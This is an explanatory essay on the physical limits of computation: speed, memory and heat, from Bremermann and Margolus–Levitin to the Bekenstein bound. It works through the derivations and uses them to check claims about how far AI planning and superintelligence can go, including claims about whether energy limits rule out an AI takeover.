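# Physical limits on computation and what they mean for AI planning

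## Planning systems, physical limits and how to check a claim about them

Physics limits what a computer, like any physical object, can do with a given amount of energy and space. The three limits that matter most for computing are how fast a machine can run, how much it can store, and how little heat it can release when it erases information. Physicists worked these out in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly without artificial intelligence in mind. People have since used them in arguments about AI, because an AI system has to compute in order to plan, so a limit on computing seems to limit planning too.

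Sources disagree about how much physical limits constrain AI. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that the thermodynamics of computation makes an AI takeover highly unlikely any time soon. Superintelligence here means a system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Stiefel and Coggan do not call superintelligence impossible in principle, though their preprint had the blunter title *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*. Another preprint, *Superintelligence as Mathematical Abstraction* (2026), declares it physically unrealizable. In contrast, the research organisation Forethought (2025) estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that chips could become millions of times more efficient before they reach the heat limit. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*,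 on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about the dangers of AI, says the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours.

The two sides agree on the equations but start from different quantities. Stiefel and Coggan start from the electricity a supercomputer uses to simulate brain tissue in fine detail, and scale that up. Forethought starts from the minimum energy that physics allows for computation and calculates how far above it today's chips are. Readers need a few definitions and a fixed order of questions to tell which calculation bears on what a planner could do.

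### Planners and optimisers

A planning system, or planner, chooses its actions by predicting what they would lead to. A chess program that looks several moves ahead is a planner, and so is a satnav that compares routes before recommending one.

An optimiser is a system that pushes its surroundings towards outcomes that rank high by some measure. Many optimisers don't plan. Natural selection pushes populations towards traits that lead to more offspring, and a thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees by reacting to the current temperature. A satnav plans a route but moves nothing unless the driver follows it. Most of the systems people worry about both plan and optimise, but physical limits affect the two differently. Limits on computation constrain planning, while changing the surroundings also takes materials, sensors, energy to move things and time for the world to respond.

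Planning can take a lot of computation because the number of possible plans multiplies with each step. The branching factor is the average number of actions available at each step. With three actions at each of four steps, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 plans, and a fifth step makes it 243. In general, a branching factor of b and a depth of d steps give bᵈ plans. Checking every one of them is called exhaustive search.

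Numbers of this kind soon become too large to write out conveniently, so much of the argument uses orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six are a factor of a million.

### Bits, operations and FLOP

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Anything with two distinguishable states can store one bit. Together, m such things have 2ᵐ possible states, and a system with N possible states can store log₂ N bits. Naming one of the 64 squares on a chessboard takes six bits, because 2⁶ is 64.

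Entropy measures, in bits, how many states a system might be in. If all N states are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N. If some are more likely than others, it is lower. In general, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the states, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Physicists usually give the same quantity in joules per kelvin.

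A computer in the middle of a calculation is in one definite state, so in principle its entropy is zero. Its memory capacity depends instead on the largest entropy it could have, which measures how many states are available for storing information.

An operation is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit or combining two bits so that the result is 1 only if both were 1. A FLOP, the usual unit of AI computation, is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (numbers stored in a form of scientific notation). A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit floating-point numbers needs thousands of elementary steps, so a limit in operations per second becomes several orders of magnitude smaller when converted to FLOP per second.

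Brains make the problem worse, because there is no agreed definition of an operation in a brain. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, give estimates that span roughly seven orders of magnitude depending on the definition. If an operation is a neuron or a synapse firing, the brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ a second. If it is a single neurotransmitter molecule binding at a synapse, the figure is around 10¹⁹. If only the information in the pattern of neural spikes counts, the figure is a few times 10¹². *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives at least 10¹⁷ FLOP per second by one definition, with a warning not to take the analogy with digital computers literally. Any claim that a machine equals some number of brains therefore depends on a definition of an operation, even if the definition isn't stated.

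### Energy, power and three example machines

Energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is the rate at which energy is used, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Despite its name, a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy, equal to what a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. Of the three machines used as examples below, the first involves energy and the other two involve power.

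In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd (2000) calculated how much computing physics would allow an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By Einstein's E = mc², its mass is equivalent to 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of that energy went into computing, the laptop could perform at most 5.43 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. Its memory would look like a plasma at a billion degrees, and Lloyd does not guarantee that anyone will ever reach these limits. The laptop is useful as an upper bound, because a task beyond it is beyond any computer of the same mass and volume.

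Epoch AI (2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimates that the computing hardware at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, could draw about 946 megawatts (MW) in November 2026. The hardware's actual draw may be lower, and the figure excludes cooling. About 80% of the time, Epoch AI's figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By the same measure, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2, at about 1,037 MW, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page still describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity.

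The third machine is a human brain, which uses about 20 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives that figure for a brain of about 1,350 grams and equates it with some 400 kilocalories of food a day. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a lower estimate of 15 watts, and Stiefel and Coggan use 12. These estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is too little to matter in an argument about orders of magnitude.

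| Machine | Energy in its mass | Power | Energy used in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate laptop | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ J | Not part of the definition | Depends on the power |
| Colossus 2 | Not needed here | 9.46 × 10⁸ W | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ J at full capacity |
| Human brain | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ J | 20 W | 6.3 × 10⁸ J |

The brain's row shows why the distinction matters. A brain weighs more than the ultimate laptop, so it contains more energy, but nearly all of that energy is in the mass of its atoms and does no computing. At 20 watts, a brain would need about 190 million years to use that much energy. Colossus 2 at full capacity would need three years to use as much energy as one kilogram of matter contains.

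A machine can also hold a fixed amount of energy while energy flows through it at a huge rate. Lloyd estimates that the ultimate laptop would need a throughput of 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts just to remove its errors, which is slightly more than the Sun's output. At that rate, it would turn over its entire mass-energy in less than a nanosecond.

Even careful writers confuse energy with power. Stiefel and Coggan present an equation for the "energy use" of a superintelligence and give the answer in watts. This is mostly a labelling error, because they then compare the result with the generating capacity of the United States, which is also in watts. Lloyd and Reilly's error is more serious. They write that American data centres consume about half a terawatt, ten times what Americans consume as food. Half a terawatt would take more than 500 sites the size of Colossus 2. Forethought puts all the world's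 data centres at 1 to 1.5% of global electricity, or about 35 to 50 gigawatts. Even if all of them were in the United States, they would use about one and a half times what Americans consume as food. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook a yearly total in terawatt-hours, which is an amount of energy, for a rate in terawatts.

A machine's computing speed is its power multiplied by its efficiency, the number of operations it gets from each joule. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) estimates a whole civilisation's computing speed by multiplying its total power, the share that goes to computing, and the computation each joule yields. Forethought gives about 10¹³ FLOP per joule for current chips. At that efficiency, Colossus 2's 946 million joules per second would yield roughly 10²² FLOP per second if all the power reached the chips, though real sites fall short of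 this.

### The three limits

Under the Margolus–Levitin limit, a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least h/4E to reach a state fully distinguishable from its current one, where h is Planck's constant. The Bekenstein bound limits the entropy of a system of energy E inside a sphere of radius R to at most 2πkER/ħc, where k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. Under the Landauer limit, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

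People often read the first as a cap on operations per second. The second, the Bekenstein bound, caps memory, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses it to make the qualitative point that any physical system holds a finite amount of information. Lloyd's figure of 2.13 × 10³¹ bits comes from a separate thermodynamic estimate that is much stricter than the Bekenstein bound.

The first two limits are calculated from an energy. The third sets a minimum energy per erased bit, so it limits speed only once the machine's power is specified. A formula given the wrong quantity still produces a number, and a reader can't detect the mistake from that number alone. For example, if someone enters Colossus 2's 946 million watts as joules, the Margolus–Levitin formula gives 5.7 × 10⁴² operations per second. That is the limit for a machine whose computing parts contain exactly one second's worth of the site's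 electricity, which is not the machine in question.

All three are far from present engineering. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes Landauer-scale targets as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

### Five questions for any claim

One hypothetical claim to check is that no machine could ever plan a company's year, because a manager with ten options a day faces 10³⁶⁵ possible plans.

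1. **Which resource does the claim say runs out?** It could be operations, memory, energy, the capacity to shed heat, or the time signals take to cross the machine. Here it is operations. Some claims that appeal to physics turn out to name no physical resource. At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list physical limits on superintelligence next to several of other kinds, among them incomplete knowledge, experiments that run only in real time, and problems that mathematics shows to be hard or undecidable. Those may bind a planner sooner, but they call for different evidence.

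2. **What is the cap for a stated machine?** "No machine" has no cap until somebody gives it an energy, a size, a temperature or a power supply. The ultimate laptop is the generous choice. In a year it could perform about 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ operations.

3. **What does the cap mean for plans?** Let the laptop check a whole plan with a single operation, which is far too kind. It then gets through every possible plan for the first 58 days and has no time left for the other 307. So the arithmetic of the claim holds up, at least for exhaustive search. This step from operations to achievements is usually the hard one. Genewein and colleagues concede that their list of limits does not easily tell anyone whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain.

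4. **Does the planner need that much?** The invented claim fails here, since companies plan their years already, with brains that run on 20 watts each. People skip nearly all the possibilities by using heuristics, rules or learned estimates of what is worth considering. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about machines: brute-force search fails even in chess, and the advances have come from searching more efficiently. The question also catches arguments that take the brain as the standard of cost. In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), Anders Sandberg observes that the brain proves only that systems of its efficiency can exist. Other systems might do the same mental work for far less energy or far more, and he concludes that a reassuring limit would have to be tighter than an energy estimate.

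5. **Does the conclusion concern ability, goals or harm?** A cap on operations can at most show what a system is unable to work out. It has no bearing on what the system aims at. Harm depends on the system's surroundings as well, including how well people can defend themselves, and If Anyone Builds It argues that a strong advantage in one or two respects may be enough to prevail. Stiefel and Coggan's main estimate is for a machine that out-thinks all eight billion people together by a factor of three, and from its electricity needs they conclude that a takeover is highly unlikely. That conclusion needs a further premise, that nothing weaker could take over, and no calculation in joules or watts can supply it.

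## How energy limits the speed of computation

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no information processor, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. He counted a bit as processed when it was sent along a channel inside the machine, such as from the memory to the arithmetic unit, and he included the power supply in the mass. He used the limit to argue that faster machines alone would never solve search problems with vast numbers of possibilities.

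A machine has to represent each bit by something physical, and Bremermann chose energy levels for his derivation. By E = mc², a one-gram machine has at most 9 × 10¹³ joules of energy. If ΔE is the smallest difference in energy that the machine can detect, it can store the most bits by dividing its energy E into E/ΔE packets, each of which stores one bit by being present or absent. Bremermann inferred from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that measuring an energy to an accuracy of ΔE takes at least h/ΔE seconds, where h is Planck's constant. So the machine can read E/ΔE bits every h/ΔE seconds. The ΔE cancels, which leaves a rate of E/h. For one gram, this is 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, which Bremermann rounded up.

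The uncertainty relation between energy and time limits how fast a system can change, not how long a measurement takes. Lloyd calls the measurement reading a fallacy, which the physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm refuted. *Quantum speed limits* (Deffner and Campbell, 2017) traces the correct version to Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm, who worked it out in the 1940s. They showed that a system needs at least a time h/4ΔE to change into a state fully distinguishable from its initial one, where ΔE is the spread of the system's energy. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* (Frank, 2005) still describes the relation as the minimum time for measuring an energy to a given precision.

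Bremermann's number has held up better than his argument for it, because Planck's constant (h) converts energy (E) into frequency, so almost any argument relating energy to speed gives E/h times a small number. The modern figure for one gram is 5.4 × 10⁴⁷ operations per second, where an operation is a bit flip, although Bremermann counted bits sent.

### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Mandelstam and Tamm's result does not limit the speed of a machine with a given average energy. A quantum system can be in several energy levels at once, and a small share of very high levels can make the spread ΔE arbitrarily large without changing the average. The minimum time h/4ΔE then becomes too short to be a useful limit. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin proved a bound that depends only on the average energy, and their proof is short enough to give in full.

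Take an isolated system whose internal forces do not change with time, and count energy from its lowest level. Let pₙ be the probability of finding the system at energy Eₙ, so that the average energy is E = Σ pₙEₙ. These probabilities stay fixed. What changes is the phase of each component, which turns like the hand of a clock, faster for higher energies. After a time t, hand number n has turned through the angle xₙ = Eₙt/ħ. The overlap between the new state and the original one is the weighted average of all the hands:

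S(t) = Σ pₙ (cos xₙ − i sin xₙ)

At the start, all the hands point the same way and S is 1. When the hands cancel out, S is 0 and the new state is fully distinguishable from the old one (orthogonal to it). At that moment, the cosines and the sines must each add up to zero.

How soon can that happen? For any x from zero upwards,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

The two sides are equal at x = 0 and x = π, and everywhere else the cosine is larger. Applying this to every hand, multiplying by pₙ and adding up gives

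Σ pₙ cos xₙ ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Σ pₙxₙ + Σ pₙ sin xₙ)

When S is 0, the sum on the left and the last sum on the right are both 0. The remaining sum, Σ pₙxₙ, is Et/ħ, or 2πEt/h. The inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t ≥ h/(4E).

The proof also shows which system is fastest. Every hand must be at 0 or π when the cancellation happens, so half the probability must be at the lowest energy level and half at an energy of 2E. One hand stays still while the other makes a half turn in a time of h/4E, then returns to its starting position after another h/4E. Deffner and Campbell report a later proof, by Levitin and Tommaso Toffoli, that essentially no other state reaches the limit. According to Lloyd, quantum logic gates made from atoms and light had reached it by 2000, provided that E counts only the energy of the interaction that drives the flip.

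E is the energy above the lowest level the system can reach. Margolus and Levitin add that if something rules out the lowest levels, E should be measured from the lowest level still available. For a machine whose atoms have to remain atoms, E therefore excludes the energy in their mass.

### Why some papers have h/2E

Many papers give the limit as h/2E, which is twice as long as h/4E. Both are correct, but h/4E applies to a system that flips back and forth, which needs only two energy levels. The h/2E limit applies to a computer running a long calculation, because it has to keep reaching states it has not been in before, and this takes more levels and so more energy.

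Margolus and Levitin work this out for a system that passes through N mutually distinguishable states at a steady pace, taking a time t over each, and then starts again. The whole cycle lasts Nt, and only energies that are whole multiples of h/Nt can repeat with that period. To keep N states distinguishable, the system must spread its probability equally over at least N of these rungs. The cheapest choice is the bottom N, numbered 0 to N − 1, whose average height is (N − 1)/2 rungs. Setting that equal to E gives

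t ≥ ((N − 1)/N) × h/2E

This is h/4E again with two states and 3h/8E with four, and it approaches h/2E as N grows. They also show that ordinary large systems can in principle pass through long sequences of very nearly distinguishable states at that pace.

The literature uses both 4E/h and 2E/h as the limit on operations per second. Lloyd uses 4E/h for simple gates and half that for operations that cycle through many states. The main figure in Margolus and Levitin's abstract comes from 2E/h. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) gives h/2E as the minimum time for a single change of state, but the two-level flip would violate that version of the theorem. A factor of two rarely decides an argument about what machines can do, but it explains why two sources that look correct disagree.

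### From joules to operations

One joule of energy present in a machine permits 4/h, or about 6 × 10³³, simple flips per second. For the ultimate laptop's 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, this comes to Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. At the other end of the scale is a single modern transistor, which according to Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, gives up about 10⁻¹⁶ joules each time it performs an operation. If that is also roughly the energy it holds while switching, the limits come out like this:

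| Energy present | Simple flips per second (4E/h) | Steps per second in a long sequence (2E/h) |
|---|---|---|
| One transistor, 10⁻¹⁶ J | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| One joule | 6.0 × 10³³ | 3.0 × 10³³ |
| One gram, as mass-energy | 5.4 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ |

Processors switch a few billion times a second, which is about a hundred million times slower than a transistor's limit, even counting only the energy it uses to switch. Lloyd gives two reasons why ordinary laptops fall so far short of their limit. Nearly all their energy is in the form of mass, as a brain's is, and they use billions of electrons to register one bit, while a quantum device can use a single particle. Designers choose to use so many electrons because the redundancy makes chips reliable and possible to manufacture.

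Dividing a fixed amount of energy among more processors doesn't raise the maximum total number of operations per second. If a machine shares its energy E equally among N gates, each gate can flip at most 4E/(Nh) times a second, so the total is at most 4E/h however many gates there are. With one joule, a single gate could flip 6 × 10³³ times a second, one flip after another. If the same joule were spread over a trillion gates, each could flip at most 6 × 10²¹ times a second, for the same total. The designer can still choose how parallel the computation is. A planner that compares many independent options can use a trillion slow gates, whereas one whose every step depends on the last would do better with a few fast ones.

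The energy in all these figures is energy the machine has, none of which it needs to use up. Frank distinguishes the energy invested in a computation from the energy dissipated by it. A joule that stays in the machine for a year permits about 2 × 10⁴¹ flips in that time, and this theorem allows the whole joule to remain at the end. A different physical principle determines how much heat a machine has to shed.

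Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, shows how easily the two get confused. He gives 2E/h as the total number of operations that a quantum computer can perform and concludes that the physical limit to the "energy efficiency of computation" is about 3.32 × 10³³ operations per joule. But 2E/h is a rate. With the missing "per second" restored, the figure no longer measures efficiency, and nobody can multiply it by an electricity supply to find out how much computing the supply will buy. (It is also about 10% too high, since 2/h is 3.02 × 10³³.)

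### Jordan's counterexample

The theorem limits how often a system can reach a state fully distinguishable from an earlier one. This limits the rate of operations only if we assume that each operation produces such a state. Flipping a bit does, and Jordan cites more than a dozen works, including Lloyd's, that treat the minimum time to reach such a state as a computer's shortest possible step. He then describes a machine for which the assumption fails.

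The machine applies G gates in a fixed order to some qubits (quantum bits). Another row of qubits serves as a clock. Exactly one clock qubit is switched on, and its position records how many gates the machine has applied. Forces between the qubits, which Jordan adapts from a design by Richard Feynman, link the clock to the calculation. When the switched-on position hops one place to the right, the next gate acts, and when it hops back, it undoes that gate. The position moves along the row without any outside drive, much as a free particle would slide along a wire.

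A quantum particle doesn't have to be in one place, so Jordan starts the clock as a wavepacket, a travelling wave spread over about G neighbouring positions. Without further changes, some of those positions would correspond to stages at which part of the work was already done. To avoid this, he adds G idle gates, which do nothing, before the calculation and another G after it. The entire wave starts over the first idle stretch, where nothing has been computed. It then moves right, crosses the calculation's G gates, and arrives over the last idle stretch, where every position corresponds to a finished calculation.

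Moving a wave that is G positions wide by one position barely changes it. The wave has to travel roughly its own width before the machine is in a distinguishable state, so the machine passes through only about three distinguishable states on the whole journey: before, during and after. This number is the same for a thousand gates as for a billion. Margolus and Levitin's theorem still holds, but the minimum time it sets for the whole calculation is little more than the minimum for flipping one bit.

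Wide waves also have little energy, just as light of long wavelength does. For a calculation of G gates, the average energy and the energy spread of Jordan's machine are both proportional to 1/G², and the calculation takes a time proportional to G². The machine's speed in gates per second is therefore proportional to 1/G, and its speed per joule is proportional to G. A long enough calculation will exceed any constant limit proposed for operations per second per joule.

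Such a small energy spread makes the timing of each gate very uncertain, but the gates still act in order because all the timings are early or late together. The wavepacket also broadens as it travels, which is a more practical problem. In Jordan's example, which has 2G idle gates at either end and a starting wave G/4 positions wide, the wave broadens by a factor of √2, and a measurement at the end finds the completed calculation with a probability of at least 88%. He also gives a second design in which the wave keeps its shape and the speed stays constant however long the calculation gets, while the energy spread falls as 1/G. Its average energy is well above the lowest level, though, so it exceeds Mandelstam and Tamm's version of the limit but not Margolus and Levitin's. Both designs fit on a flat grid where only nearby qubits interact, at most four at a time.

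Jordan thinks it unlikely that physics allows unlimited speed, and his designs do not show that it does. With forces of a fixed strength, the first design runs slower as the calculation gets longer, and only its speed relative to its energy rises. For the speed to grow at a fixed energy, the forces would have to strengthen in proportion to G or G², depending on the design. Jordan leaves open whether a better design could avoid this requirement, and whether computation at such low energies could survive noise and imperfect construction. The clock also needs about as many qubits as there are gates, unless more qubits interact at once.

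Jordan shows that energy alone does not limit the speed of computation. One way to recover a limit is to assume a maximum density of qubits and a maximum signal speed. A gate that acts on two neighbouring qubits then takes at least as long as a signal takes to pass between them. If the qubits are one ten-billionth of a metre apart, about the width of an atom, and signals travel at the speed of light, each gate takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, so any one pair can undergo at most about 3 × 10¹⁸ gates per second. This limit does not depend on energy. Jordan warns that the idea of neighbouring qubits may stop being clear at the extreme densities where gravity matters, so he doubts that the argument extends to the smallest scales.

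A different extra assumption can come from gravity. *Spacetime foam* (2008) derives limits on a simple computer from limits on how accurate and how long-lived a clock can be. For a computer of mass m that stores I bits and performs ν operations per bit per second, it gives Iν ≲ mc²/ħ, which is the energy limit again up to a small factor, and ν ≲ c³/Gm, where G here is the gravitational constant. Multiplying the two gives Iν² ≲ c⁵/ħG, which does not depend on the mass. For a memory the size of the ultimate laptop's, this permits about 4 × 10²⁷ operations per bit per second. The laptop's own rate is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹, well below this gravitational limit.

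### The cost of correcting errors

Reilly and Lloyd keep 4E/h as the upper limit on speed and do not discuss Jordan's construction. They use the limit to define a physical counterpart of running time, which is a system's energy multiplied by the time the computation takes, expressed as a number of flips. For memory, they use the difference between a system's maximum possible entropy and its actual entropy, since only that difference is available to hold useful information.

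The paper's main result is that a physical machine that makes errors uses up blank memory in proportion to the number of operations it performs, even when its program could in theory run forever in a fixed amount of memory. If each operation goes wrong with a small probability ε, it adds about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of disorder. The machine must store or expel those bits, and it needs blank bits each time it corrects an error.

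Even if the ultimate laptop made only one error in 10¹⁵ operations, it would produce about 3 × 10³⁷ bits of disorder per second. With nowhere to send them, its 2 × 10³¹ bits of memory would fill up in less than a microsecond. The problem is worse for black holes, which Lloyd has long treated as the extreme case of a compact computer. By Reilly and Lloyd's formulas, a one-kilogram black hole could perform about 5 × 10³⁴ operations before it evaporated, but would have room for only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. They judge error correction physically intractable even for very small black holes.

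The lessons they draw for AI are much weaker. They infer that AI will need new kinds of machine, perhaps closer to biochemistry than to digital logic, because training a large language model takes 10⁵ times as much power as a brain uses. They also present their formula for physical time as evidence of an inescapable trade-off between speed and energy efficiency. This repeats Özkural's confusion of energy present, which is what the formula contains, with energy spent, which is what efficiency concerns. The comparison with the brain may be a good reason to look for better hardware, but the speed limit isn't, because both brains and chips are very far from reaching it.

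### Speeding up a computer by relativity

Everything so far concerns how fast a computer runs by its own clock. Relativity also allows more time to pass for the computer than for the person waiting. In the twin paradox, the twin who accelerates away and comes back ages less than the one who stays behind. A user could likewise leave the computer coasting, accelerate away, and return when it has finished.

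Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, calculate how much this could gain. If the user feels a steady acceleration a for a time τ, the computer gets more running time by a factor of

α = 2 sinh(aτ/2c) / (aτ/c)

At an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, a trip that lasts one year for the traveler gives the computer less than 5% more time to run. A ten-year trip gives it about 17 times as long, or nearly 170 years.

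The Unruh effect limits the gain. Quantum theory predicts that, through this effect, an accelerating observer measures a temperature in empty space proportional to the acceleration. The highest temperature T that a user can survive therefore limits their acceleration, and Borsten and Kim obtain ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ. They find limits of a similar form in several curved spacetimes.

In practice this limit is very loose. For a user who can tolerate 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it would allow α to grow by a factor of e about 10¹⁴ times per second. Reaching that temperature would take an acceleration of 7 × 10²² metres per second squared. Limits on fuel and the strength of materials would stop the user long before reaching that acceleration.

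The result matters more for claims about *infinite* speed-up. General relativity alone allows spacetimes in which a computer can run forever while its user waits a finite time. Such a computer could decide whether any given program ever stops, which no ordinary computer can do for every program. Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects block these schemes. In one scheme, the computer is exposed to faint thermal radiation forever, and eventually a particle energetic enough to destroy it arrives. Their case against using a rotating black hole is less secure because it relies on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity.

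They also leave out a case that would apply to software. An observer made purely of information could travel as a light signal and experience no time on the way. But the rest of the world would age along with the computer, so a planner that skipped ahead like this, or its user, would avoid the wait without gaining any time to plan before events overtook it.

### What can safely be claimed

The safest claim about speed applies to machines in which each operation takes a gate of its own from one state to a fully distinguishable one. It is a theorem that such a machine performs at most 4E/h operations per second, where E is the gates' total energy in joules above the lowest level they can reach and h is Planck's constant. For a kilogram of matter, this limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all of the mass counts as usable energy.

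No one has proved the stronger claim that no computer of any design can exceed 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram. Anyone who makes this claim should state the further assumption it depends on, such as a limit on the density of information, the speed of signals or the strength of forces. Jordan's machine is not evidence that a practical computer could exceed this rate, because it gains its advantage by having almost no energy and sacrifices speed to do so.

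The difference hardly matters for today's AI. Colossus 2 performs perhaps 10²⁶ operations per second, counted in elementary steps rather than FLOP. That is about 25 orders of magnitude below the energy limit for a single kilogram, so the limit gives no reason why a present or planned system must fail at some task. This gap does not measure how far chips can improve, because a chip cannot compute with the energy in the mass of its atoms.

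## How size and energy limit memory and signal speed

The Bekenstein bound limits a machine's memory by its energy and size. Dividing the entropy formula given earlier, 2πkER/ħc, by k ln 2 turns it into bits:

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

Here I is the number of bits, and E includes the energy in the machine's mass. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so the ultimate laptop, with 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, can store at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's figure for the same machine is 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, about 75 billion times smaller. The gap is large because the bound assumes almost nothing about what the machine is made of.

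### Bekenstein's argument

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein published the bound in 1981, in *Universal upper bound on the entropy-to-energy ratio for bounded systems*. He had proposed in 1972 that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Otherwise, dropping a box of hot gas into a black hole would reduce total entropy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. For the law to hold, the horizon has to grow enough to make up for the entropy lost with the gas. Bousso (2018) goes through the steps in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*.

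Someone who wants to break the second law needs the black hole to grow as little as possible. They can lower the box slowly on a string, so that its weight does useful work at the top and less energy reaches the hole. If the box were a single point, they could lower it all the way to the horizon and extract all its energy, and the hole would not grow at all. But a box of radius R starts to enter the hole when its centre is still a distance R from the horizon. By then its remaining energy, as measured from far away, is E × R/2r, where r is the radius of the horizon. Since r = 2GM/c² for a hole of mass M, dropping the box adds a mass of

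δM = ER/4GM

A black hole of mass M has an entropy of 4πkGM²/ħc, so this extra mass raises its entropy by

δS = (8πkGM/ħc) × δM = 2πkER/ħc

The box cannot have contained more entropy than this, or the total entropy would have fallen. The gravitational constant and the mass of the black hole cancel, so the result depends only on the box and should hold even for a box that never goes near a black hole.

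### Disputes over the bound and Casini's proof

Physicists argued about the bound through the 1980s and 1990s. William Unruh and Robert Wald held that known quantum effects protect the second law without the bound. Other critics offered counterexamples, such as quantum fields between metal walls, which can have negative energy. If E is negative, the bound requires negative entropy, which is impossible. Bekenstein replied that E must include the walls, whose mass far outweighs the negative energy. Bousso thinks this reply risked making the bound trivial, because hardly any system comes near it once all that mass is included.

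The radius is just as hard to define. Page (2018) points out in *The Bekenstein Bound* that an atom's quantum state fades with distance but never quite reaches zero, so strictly only an infinite sphere encloses it. He also shows that the bound fails under one careful definition of entropy, energy and radius. But in his worked example, it fails only where it would allow less than 0.0002 bits, which makes no difference to a computer's memory.

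In *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, Casini (2008) avoided these problems by starting from a region of space instead of an object. Even an empty region has entropy from quantum fluctuations, so he counted only the entropy that the object adds. He replaced the product of E and R with a quantity, K, defined by the fluctuations of the empty region.

The proof is easiest to follow with ordinary probabilities. Let qₙ be the probability that the region is in state n when it is empty, and pₙ the probability when it contains the object. Define Kₙ by writing qₙ = e^(−Kₙ)/Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The relative entropy, Σ pₙ ln(pₙ/qₙ), measures how easily an observer could tell the two situations apart, and it is never negative. Substituting for qₙ gives

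Σ pₙ ln(pₙ/qₙ) = ΔK − ΔS ≥ 0

where ΔK and ΔS are the amounts by which the object raises the average of K and the entropy (here without the factor k). So ΔS can't exceed ΔK. The quantum proof has the same steps, with matrices in place of the probabilities.

If the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, K is the energy at each point times its distance from the boundary, summed over the region and multiplied by 2π/ħc. An object with energy E centred a distance R from the boundary therefore has ΔK ≈ 2πER/ħc, which is Bekenstein's formula.

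Casini's version also removes a long-standing counterexample. *Introduction to Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2024) describes it for a world with N kinds of particle that differ only in name. A box holding one particle of unknown kind has an entropy of ln N, which grows with N while the energy stays the same, so a large enough N seems to break the bound. But each extra kind of particle also adds fluctuations to empty space, which make the particle harder to detect, and ΔS stops growing before it passes the limit. Casini concludes that the bound adds no constraint beyond what quantum theory already implies.

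### Which kinds of information the bound limits

A limit on entropy does not automatically limit the information someone can use. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested the connection by calculating how much information a sender could communicate to a receiver. The sender stays still, can act anywhere in space, and encodes a message by choosing among many kinds of particle. The receiver accelerates, which hides part of space from view and adds noise through the Unruh effect.

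The bound limits both the number of ordinary bits and the number of qubits that get through. More kinds of particle give the sender more possible messages, but beyond a certain point the noise makes the messages impossible to tell apart.

The bound fails for a weaker resource called zero-bits. These let a receiver test whether any one candidate message matches what the sender sent, but not read out the message itself. The number of zero-bits grows without limit as the number of kinds of particle increases, even when the noise is so strong that less than one ordinary bit gets through. Hayden and Wang show this for an idealised type of wave and leave it to later work to confirm it for realistic ones. They also show that if the sender's region and energy are limited too, even zero-bits obey a Bekenstein bound.

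A planner's memory is closest to this last case, because the machine writes and reads it within its own volume. The Bekenstein bound is therefore a safe upper limit on how much a planner can store.

### Why the tighter estimate is more useful

The Bekenstein bound is famous for its generality. Calculating it requires only a system's energy and radius, not knowledge of what particles exist or how the system works. But ordinary machines never get close to the bound, and Bekenstein (2014), in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, called it "not strong enough to be of practical use" for limiting a planned computer memory.

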